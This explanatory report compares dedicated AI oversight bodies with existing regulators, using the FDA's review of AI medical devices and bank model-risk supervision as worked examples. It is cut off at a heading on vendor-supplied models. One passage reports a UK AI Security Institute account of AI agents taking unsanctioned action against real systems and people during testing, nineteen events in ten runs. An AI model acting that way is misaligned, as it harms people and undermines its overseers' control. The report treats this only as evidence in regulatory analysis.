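# Overseeing AI: Dedicated AI Bodies Compared with Existing Regulators and Command Structures

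## Two ways to oversee AI and three tests for comparing them

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking AI systems, setting rules for the people who build and use them, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Governments can give that work to institutions they already have. For example, a medical device regulator can check the AI inside medical devices, a bank supervisor can review the models that banks use to approve loans, and military commanders can be responsible for the software their units use. Governments can also create a body that deals only with AI, as the United Kingdom did in 2023 and the European Union (EU) did in 2024. No such body is much more than three years old, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is over a century old.

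An existing institution is a regulator, supervisor or command structure that predates its AI duties and has other duties too. One that oversees a single industry, such as banking, is a sector regulator. A dedicated AI body is a public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI and does nothing else. In a combined design, a dedicated AI body supplies expertise or rules, and existing institutions handle enforcement in their own fields.

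### One missed tumour under each arrangement

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks suspicious spots on chest scans. It works well on scans from new machines but misses small tumours on scans from older ones, and nobody at the hospital knows this.

In the United States, the FDA, an existing institution that regulates all medical devices, oversees the software. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a forward-looking study of whether the device works in the clinic, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, so the trouble with older scanners could easily go undetected. After clearance, the FDA depends heavily on others to notice problems. Its adverse event database holds reports from manufacturers,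 hospitals, distributors and volunteers, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). If the reports point to a defect, the usual remedy is a recall, in which the manufacturer corrects the product or takes it off the market.

If a dedicated AI body responsible for AI in every industry oversaw the same software, its staff would probably start with the system itself, checking which scans the developer trained it on and how its error rate varies between scanners. If the developer built the tool on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, the staff could look for the same weakness in other products that use the model. They would be less likely to hear about the missed tumours, because hospitals already report device problems to someone else. They might also lack the power to act on what they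 found.

The EU combines the two approaches. According to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, most diagnostic imaging software counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024 because medical device law already requires an outside assessor to examine it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains how oversight is divided. The assessor, called a "notified body", must be independent of the manufacturer and examines the product before sale. A national market surveillance authority checks products after sale and can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines. If the software runs on a general-purpose model, only the EU's AI Office can enforce the Act against the model's developer, so a case of missed tumours at one hospital could involve all three bodies.

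Much of this does not yet apply to the hospital's software. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* reported that EU negotiators had postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical products to 2 August 2028. The deal became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Until August 2028, regulators must oversee the tool mainly under medical device law. Ireland planned a simpler version of the combined design. Technology's Legal Edge's *Ready, set, regulate* (2025) describes a new National AI Office that would coordinate the existing authorities and give them shared access to technical experts.

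### Testing, making rules and compelling

The term "AI regulator" covers at least three jobs, and many bodies do only one of them. Testing means measuring what a system does. Making rules means deciding what developers and users must do. Compelling means demanding documents, ordering a product off the market or fining a company that refuses.

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models, but it has no statutory mandate and examines only those that companies choose to submit, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, complained that the Security Institute's work had no connection to regulatory action, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The EU's AI Office has a much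 broader role. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself, is responsible for guidelines and codes of practice, and can fine developers or require them to withdraw a model, although EU legislators make the binding rules.

Differences in legal powers complicate any comparison of old and new institutions. The FDA can block a product, but the UK institute cannot. If the FDA gets more defects corrected, the reason may be its legal powers rather than its age or its other duties.

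### The three tests

The first test is whether an arrangement catches failures, which includes finding them before they cause harm, finding them afterwards, and getting them corrected. An institution can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a trial on scans from many hospitals might expose the tumour tool's weakness before sale. If it does not, somebody has to connect a run of late diagnoses with the software. Even then, the manufacturer may issue a fix that some hospitals never install.

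Written rules are often weak at each of these points. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Ninety involve organisations assessing themselves and thirty allow an independent assessor (some provisions allow either). For failures after release, they split a duty to report serious incidents into four parts: whom to tell, which event triggers the duty, how soon the report is due, and what happens to an organisation that fails to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three set both a deadline and a consequence. None imposes a binding duty to report a near miss, such as a tumour that the software overlooked but a radiologist spotted.

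The test of expertise is whether an institution has skilled staff and keeps their knowledge through budget cuts and changes of leadership. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, write that an agency needs some people who can test a system before use and others who can monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it. They add that funding has to continue after the government has announced its strategy. For the tumour tool, an agency needs someone who can scrutinise the developer's accuracy figures and someone who knows what a missed tumour of a given size means for a patient. If the only official who knew that an earlier version worked poorly with older scanners resigns, the next reviewer should be able to find that out from the agency's files.

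The test for responsibility is whether a stated rule requires a named person or organisation to answer, with a stated consequence. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a standard treatment in the study of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a supervisory agency. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens held that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates accountability from merely providing information. Publishing a tool's error rates is therefore not enough, since no particular forum has to examine them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of large language models, applies the idea to AI using five elements (actor, forum, standards, process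 and implications) and treats accountability as absent if any is missing.

If the tumour tool fails, responsibility could lie with the manufacturer, the developer of the underlying model, the assessor who approved the product, the hospital, or the radiologist who trusted its result. Each can blame another unless a rule settles in advance who is responsible. Somebody should also be able to ask the regulator why it let the product through.

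Bovens also observed that the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings, and parliaments apply the pressure for them. A testing institute without legal powers could work the same way if some other body can act on its reports and regularly does. Bovens counted informal consequences, such as bad publicity, but the test here requires stated ones. That makes it easier to apply and somewhat unfair to places where informal pressure works. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal status.

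### Why the record is hard to read

Recall counts are an ambiguous measure of how well a regulator catches failures. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8 percent, at a median of 1.2 years after FDA authorisation. A high count may mean that the FDA and manufacturers find defects quickly or that the FDA authorised too many defective products, while a low count could result from excellent products or from nobody looking for defects. Recalls of this kind are also voluntary, so the figure partly reflects how readily companies admit to problems. There is some evidence that weak checks before sale contribute to recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* linked missing information on clinical performance to a higher risk of recall, but this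 is an association and doesn't show how many defective devices are still in use.

Undetected failures leave no record. When software overlooks a tumour, the hospital's files show a clear scan. A later diagnosis may look like a new cancer, or like one that no radiologist could have seen. The only way to know whether the software missed something is to follow patients and compare their outcomes, which rarely happens. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of the 1,357 devices on the US market have been tested this way.

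Old and new bodies also oversee different kinds of AI. The FDA mostly reviews products with one stated purpose, and 78 percent of the cleared AI devices are for radiology. Testing institutes examine general-purpose models, which can't be judged against a single purpose. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Comparing those nineteen events with 43 recalled devices would not show which kind of body oversees AI better. It is more useful to take a known failure and ask who noticed it, how long that took, and whether anyone then fixed it.

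### How common each arrangement is

Schwab and colleagues offer the fullest count of who oversees AI. They cover twenty jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None of them is home to a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. An AI model did much of the first extraction, a researcher checked each entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The search produced 101 documents, which name 144 public bodies in total.

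Governments created only 31 of the 144 bodies for AI. The rest, nearly four in five, are older; 84 of them have since acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI without one. Ministries (53) and sector regulators (33) make up most of the list. Schwab and colleagues class just nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those (the UK institute and its counterparts in Canada, Germany, India and Australia) have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

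Older institutions hold most of the enforcement powers. About 48 percent of all 144 bodies have them, compared with four of the 31 new ones: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the count includes any body with such powers, such as a central bank that can revoke licences, even if it has never used them on AI.

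The study also suggests what governments gain and lose by using sector regulators. None of the financial regulators' guidance on AI is statute, but it carries weight because the banks that receive it already answer to the regulator that wrote it. However, reporting duties still cover only the same kinds of events as before, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however much damage it does.

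A European count shows a similar pattern. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies in 30 countries and found that 67 percent of the countries spread enforcement of the AI Act across existing authorities, while another 26.7 percent have one lead body. Some of these lead bodies are new, such as the agency Spain set up to enforce the Act, but others are existing regulators, such as the Dutch data protection authority and the Belgian telecoms regulator. Countries have been slow to appoint authorities. Marcelin noted that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission listed national contact points for eight of the 27 member states, though Cabas Arráiz found that the Commission's lists lag behind national decisions.

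These are counts of mandates, so a body with wide powers and no staff scores the same as one with hundreds of engineers. Schwab and colleagues chose their jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions do not describe the whole world. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the frontier models, and defence everywhere. The 144 therefore do not include the FDA, the US bank supervisors or any military chain of command.

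## Medical devices: AI under the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had authorised about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total above 1,600 in September. The agency has three decades of experience with AI products, far more than any dedicated AI body. The chest-scan software that misses small tumours on images from older scanners will illustrate the agency's methods at each stage.

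### From software to cleared device

The manufacturer has to work out whether its software is a medical device, because the FDA has no authority over software that isn't. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded programs for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The tumour tool fits none of these exclusions. It is designed to detect disease, and a radiologist can see the spots it marks but can't check why it marked them.

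A device's risk class determines how much evidence the FDA requires. Makers of all devices must register, report adverse events and run a quality management system. High-risk (Class III) devices also need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices are moderate-risk (Class II) and go through 510(k) clearance. If no comparable device is already on the market, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the "De Novo" route and show that the device itself is safe and effective. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reported that 877 of 903 AI devices had come through 510(k) and only 22 through De Novo.

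For a 510(k), the manufacturer compares its product with one already on the market, called a predicate, on intended use, technology and performance. The maker of the tumour tool might run its software on several hundred stored scans with known diagnoses and show that it finds as many tumours as the predicate does. If few of those scans came from older machines, this retrospective test won't reveal the software's weakness on them. It also won't show whether radiologists look less carefully once the software has found nothing. A prospective study, which follows new patients in working hospitals, could reveal both problems.

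The tool doesn't need such a study because it only has to match its predicate, which may never have had one either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in evidence pass from one product to the next this way. Makers of AI devices also cite older products with no AI capabilities as predicates, according to Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis. He spoke to Reuters for *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which Tuoi Tre News republished.

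Hayes reported that 505 of the 903 devices, or 56 percent, had a clinical study at the time of clearance, although many of the studies were retrospective. Only 145 of them reported results by sex, and 117 by age. Tinglong Dai, who researches AI devices at Johns Hopkins University, explained the missing studies to the trade publication MedTech Dive by saying "it's not required, and so people don't do it". In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance on choosing predicates and on when a 510(k) needs clinical data, but two years later it had not finalised either.

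### Updates under a change control plan

Manufacturers of AI products often want to retrain them after clearance. Device law is designed for products that stay largely the same, so a substantial change generally requires a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in its original application what it intends to change and how it will assess each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA first proposed the idea in 2019 and published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

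The maker of the tumour tool could plan to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan would include a test that each new version must pass, such as finding at least as many small tumours as the previous version. Hospitals would get improvements sooner, and FDA reviewers would have more time for new products. However, the maker would check each version itself, and the plan would cover only the changes the maker had foreseen. If nobody suspected a problem with older scanners, the yearly test might not include scans from them, and each new version could pass with the same weakness.

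### What adverse event reports can prove

Once the tool is in use, its manufacturer must report adverse events to the FDA. Doctors, patients and carers may report them voluntarily, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. According to figures in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, hospitals and other care facilities file only about 0.5 percent of the reports, and voluntary reporters file about 0.7 percent. The FDA therefore learns about most problems from the industry that sells the products.

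The database is poorly suited to AI errors even when somebody notices them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Many fields were empty, and much of the remaining information was inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing on the size, origin or representativeness of the data used to train and validate the models, although the paper considers these among the most significant risks. A report on the tumour tool might record a missed tumour but not that the training data contained too few scans from older machines. AI devices don't have their own codes either, so researchers have to search by product name and read the results by hand.

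Of the 43 recalled devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* by Ren, Fraser, Caiani and others, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Matching by name probably missed some reports and notices. Even so, it seems that manufacturers found many of these defects in other ways, such as their own testing, and that public reports would not have given the FDA much warning.

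Reuters found many reports of problems with the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, but no agreed cause. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so on the market. Acclarent added machine learning to the system in 2021, and the FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury.

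The increase from eight reports to at least 100 does not show that AI was to blame. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, explains that MAUDE does not record how many procedures surgeons perform with a device, so the increase could partly reflect more operations. Publicity can also encourage people to report, and one incident can produce several reports. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to the lawsuits, so an investigator could not use those two cases alone to separate the effect of the software from anything else they had in common. The investigator would need to know how many operations took place before and after the change, and would need records from the system itself to tell a software error from a surgical one.

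The reports are still useful as a warning, because several accounts of wrong instrument positions give the FDA a specific fault to look for, whether or not machine learning caused it. The FDA's follow-up is harder to see. Reuters identified 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed those cases and concluded that its device had missed only one event. The US health department, which includes the FDA, said it does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters, so the public cannot tell whether the agency checked Medtronic's conclusion.

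### What the recall studies found

If the manufacturer of the tumour tool confirms the defect, it will probably recall the product by correcting the software. Recalls are normally voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a company fails to act on a danger to health. Such orders are rare, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025).

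In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) mainly asked whether weak evidence before clearance leads to more recalls. They compared the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with its recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3 percent). They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, which gave 182 events, about three per recalled device. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events.

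About 43 percent of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This comparison shows how early the recalls came rather than how often devices had them, although Reuters described it as twice the recall rate. Only about 3.4 percent of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units and are better at finding faults. The study relied on public validation reports, so a device with an unpublished trial would have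 counted as unvalidated. It also left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, and followed devices cleared after 2022 only briefly.

Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices authorised up to 31 August 2024 and found a weaker link. In the raw figures, manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 percent of those without one, and 7.2 percent of those whose public documents left this unclear. The researchers then estimated how each of more than 30 characteristics affected time to recall. Missing study information was associated with a hazard of recall 1.39 times as high, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be anything from a small reduction to a large increase. They still counted this as evidence of higher risk because their threshold was an 80 percent probability that the hazard was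 higher.

They used a statistical method that shrinks weak associations, because 43 recalls are few for so many characteristics. This may explain part of the difference from Lee's result. Their predictions are also uncertain. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware, they put the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 percent with a clinical study (interval 1.2 to 12.7) and 4.9 percent without one (1.6 to 16.8). Both papers link clinical studies to a lower risk of recall, but neither shows that requiring a study would have prevented the recalls.

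Lee and colleagues report 60 recalled devices and Ren and colleagues report 43, partly because Lee and colleagues covered 47 more products and almost three more months. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues also searched the recall database themselves, while Ren and colleagues reused the data collected for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Lee and colleagues' timeline includes recalls from before a device's clearance, which suggests that some of the recalls they matched to devices involved earlier versions of the same product. The figure of 182 is larger because it counts recall events, and one device can have many.

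Recalls of AI devices often involve machines in which AI is only one component. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of standalone software. The hazard of recall was 4.45 times as high for combined products (1.92 to 10.66), a much firmer result than the one for clinical studies. The tumour tool is standalone software, so the overall recall rate probably overstates its recall risk. The rate may still understate the risk of an undetected error, because a missed tumour is harder to notice than a broken part.

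Chen and colleagues compared the causes of recalls in AI devices with those in other products. They found 162 recalls among 878 AI devices and 43,100 among 167,864 other devices cleared through 510(k). Software problems caused 46 percent of the AI recalls, 9 percent of the others, and 39 percent of those in a third group of software-related devices. Much of the difference between AI and other devices may therefore come from software in general, although the third group's share is inflated because the researchers assembled it partly by searching recall records for the word "software". Only seven AI recalls followed a software change. A change control plan could make such failures more or less common.

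These numbers do not show that AI devices fail more often. Simple division gives about 18 recalls per 100 AI devices and 26 per 100 other devices, but many of those other devices have been on sale for much longer. Manufacturers also report the causes of recalls themselves, and in 23 percent of the AI recalls they were still investigating.

### The case for the existing system

Most AI devices have never been recalled, and Lee and colleagues estimate that 91.8 percent go five years without a recall. When the FDA learns of a defect, it can inspect the manufacturer, issue a warning letter or order a recall. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's device centre issued 59 warning letters and 110 recall communications in 2025, more of each than in the previous year. These figures cover all devices, not only those that use AI. Congress can also adapt device law to AI, as it did by creating change control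 plans. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders conclude that the FDA needs no new powers.

The critics mainly reply that a low recall rate is reassuring only if failures come to light, and the state of MAUDE gives little reason to think they do. Correction can also be slow. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recall events were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. They propose requiring prospective studies or granting clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Dai, speaking to MedTech Dive, suggested a five-year limit.

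These changes would leave the FDA in charge. Auclair and Singh instead propose a separate health AI agency in *Create an Agile New Agency to Regulate the AI-Enabled Ecosystem*. A new agency would still depend on hospitals to notice errors. Regularly checking the software's results against later diagnoses would help either regulator more than another count of recalls.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress then ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal authority to monitor these devices.

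### The loss of AI reviewers

Judging the tumour tool's accuracy figures requires specialists, and the FDA lost many of them in 2025. Current and former employees told Reuters that the agency had expanded its AI staff about four years earlier. Many of the recruits joined a unit that tested algorithms in different clinical situations, tried to make them fail and explained the results to senior regulators. The unit had about 40 people in early 2025, and about 15 then left, some laid off and others by choice. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which develops policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff.

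The Trump administration made the first cuts in February, dismissing employees on probation, typically those with less than two years at the agency. Fortune (2025) reported that the dismissals hit AI and digital health, where the FDA had been trying to add staff. The administration soon reversed some of the dismissals, and SC Media, citing the *New York Times*, reported that those reinstated included 12 people who review AI software. In April, about 200 more people lost their jobs at the device centre, but Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* found that most worked in administration and communications.

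Experienced staff kept leaving after the layoffs. In December, the health news site STAT reported the departure of the digital health centre's acting deputy director, who had spent 15 years at the FDA (Aguilar, 2025). The device centre employed 2,260 people in 2024 and had lost about 22 percent of them by August 2025, according to a ProPublica count that MedTech Dive cited. The centre omitted the staffing total from its next annual report.

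MedTech Dive reported that the centre authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 the year before, and was on track to meet its main targets for review times. However, the centre published 21 guidance documents, down from 38. These figures do not show whether reviewers examined each AI product as carefully as before. Two former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled, and a former reviewer said staff were more likely to miss things. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and continues to recruit specialists.

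The centre seems to have lost some of its institutional memory. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the agency had advised a client on how to analyse an AI product's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. Other advisers said that new reviewers had taken over applications and contradicted their predecessors. Lawyers for device companies have an interest in predictable decisions, and a stricter reviewer may sometimes be right. But the tumour tool's manufacturer would have trouble planning a study if the agency's requirements changed with its staff. Replacing the experts will be slow. A former official estimated that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training.

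Dismissing people on probation fell heavily on fields where the FDA had recently been hiring, so being a long-established agency did not protect its newest expertise. A newly created AI agency might have fared worse in the same cuts, since most of its staff would have been on probation.

### Generative AI and software outside review

The FDA's long experience is mostly with products that do one defined task. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests and may invent facts. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, the FDA gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough designation", which offers closer contact with reviewers and faster review but does not permit sale.

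The FDA is still deciding how to review medical devices that use generative AI. On 18 August, the agency's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback to Inform Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) announced a discussion paper covering risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which had lost a third of its staff, led the work. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). On that scale, a chatbot that explains a scan to a patient would need less scrutiny than one that orders further treatment. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS counted more than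 500 comments on the paper in *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

Many generative products will run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may not want to share the model's details with the device maker. The FDA's paper suggests letting the model's developer send information directly to the agency, which would keep it confidential. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compared this to how the FDA learns what is in a drug capsule when a separate company makes it. Participation would be voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand information from model developers.

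Some software won't reach FDA reviewers. In 2026 the agency updated its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support, and the Congressional Research Service describes the changes as somewhat deregulatory. The FDA had also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review, which could have included products like the tumour tool. A general chatbot may not count as a device if its developer does not intend it for medical use, though doctors told Reuters that many patients use chatbots to diagnose themselves.

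The FDA is postponing review of certain other products. Under a pilot that began accepting applicants in January 2026, manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data on patients in a government payment programme. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care, excludes devices that could pose a serious risk, and expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually. The pilot could produce the evidence from real use that 510(k) clearance often lacks, but patients will use the products before the FDA has reviewed them.

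### Who answers when a cleared tool errs

If the tumour tool misses a cancer and the patient dies, the manufacturer has the clearest legal duties. It must report the death if it learns that the software may have contributed, and it must have a system for investigating and correcting defects. The family can also sue, with a better chance of compensation if the device had 510(k) clearance than if it had passed the stricter premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to bring state-law claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, partly because that review concerns equivalence more than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked many such claims over devices with premarket approval.

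The TruDi lawsuits show how difficult it can be to identify the responsible company. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Johnson & Johnson owned Acclarent when the AI features were added, but it referred questions from Reuters to Integra, which later bought Acclarent. One patient alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. A court order keeps the supporting material confidential, so other hospitals cannot use it to judge the system.

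Manufacturers can also attribute problems to users, as Medtronic did when it put some of the heart monitor incidents down to "user confusion". Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported problems with recalled AI devices concerned use, including failures to use the software as the manufacturer expected. They suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in conditions different from the original ones. The tumour tool's trouble with older scanners could be an example. The manufacturer might call it misuse, and the hospital could reply that nobody had warned it about older machines.

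The radiologist signs the diagnosis and can face a malpractice claim for relying on software that wrongly reported a scan as normal. The hospital chose the software and connected it to its scanners, but FDA clearance does not require the hospital to test it on them first. No rule settles in advance who should have caught the error, though a court may divide the blame if someone sues.

The FDA itself answers mainly to Congress, which can question officials, change their powers or cut their budget. A family would struggle to sue the agency for clearing the tool, because federal law protects officials' discretionary decisions from most claims for damages. Under a five-year agreement with the industry, companies pay the device centre fees and the centre commits to goals. The goals MedTech Dive describes concern review times and hiring, so the centre has to account publicly for a late decision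 on the tumour tool, but not for clearing a version that misses tumours.

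## Banks: AI under model risk supervision

Bank supervisors expect each bank to check its own models, and they send examiners to judge how well it does so. Unlike the FDA, which examines a device before anyone can sell it, they rarely approve a model in advance, apart from some that large banks use to calculate their capital. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share this work. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79 percent of US banks. They usually do so alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

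The method comes from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after its cover letter. It defines model risk as the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017 but generally did not expect it to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets (FDIC, 2024). Supervisors replaced the guidance in April 2026, but its basic method survives and is easiest to understand in the original.

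### A credit-scoring model from inventory to audit

Suppose a bank trains an AI model on its past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default within two years. Most of those loans went to people with a regular salary. The bank then starts lending through a phone app, and many of the new applicants are self-employed. The model underestimates their risk of default without anyone at the bank knowing.

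The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition didn't depend on the technology, so an AI system that produced credit scores counted as a model, just as a simple scoring formula did. A customer service chatbot might not have counted, because its output is text rather than a number.

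The bank lists the model in an inventory of every model in use, under development or recently retired. The entry describes the model's purpose and any limits on its use, names the people responsible for building and checking it, and gives the dates of past and planned checks. If the entry restricts the scoring model to salaried customers, the team behind the app could discover the problem before launch.

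People who did not build the model and have no stake in the result should validate it before the bank uses it. They examine the design and check whether the past loans resemble the loans the bank now intends to make. They also change the inputs slightly, for example by raising an applicant's income by $50 a month, to see whether the score jumps for no good reason. If they find a serious defect, the bank should either not use the model or tightly restrict its use until someone fixes the defect.

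Monitoring starts when the model goes into use. The bank can compare the model's scores with those from a credit bureau and record how often loan officers overrule them. If officers keep rejecting self-employed applicants whom the model rates as safe, they may have noticed something the validators missed. The 2011 guidance also called for a review of every model at least once a year.

The bank then compares the model's forecasts with what borrowers did. Suppose the model predicts that 3 percent of 10,000 self-employed borrowers will default, and 5 percent do. If defaults were independent, the actual total would rarely differ from the expected 300 by more than about 35 through chance, so 500 defaults would be strong evidence of a problem. A recession could also have caused them, so validators would want to know whether the forecasts for salaried borrowers were wrong too. Because the full results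 take two years, the guidance recommended early warning measures, which could include missed first payments.

Banks can notice a model's mistakes more easily than hospitals can, because a default appears in the bank's accounts while a missed tumour may go unrecorded. But a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the model had instead overestimated the risk of lending to self-employed people, the bank's loans would perform well and the error could last for years.

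All these checks depend on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator has poor incentives if their bonus depends on the number of loans made, and no influence if the head of lending can ignore their report. The guidance also warned that a model's users are less likely to question results that favour them.

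The board of directors has ultimate responsibility for model risk and usually delegates the work of managing it to senior managers. The model owner, normally in the business unit that uses the model, is accountable for its use and performance. Control staff organise validation and can restrict a model's use. Internal auditors check whether the validators were competent and independent and finished their work on time. Auditors who have validated models themselves should not take part in assessing the bank's overall system for managing model risk.

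This divides responsibility more clearly than in the case of the tumour tool, where no rule settled who should have caught the error. But the system mainly protects the bank. Applicants whom the model wrongly rejects have no role in it and must rely on other laws, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles them to the reasons for a rejection.

### When a vendor supplies the model

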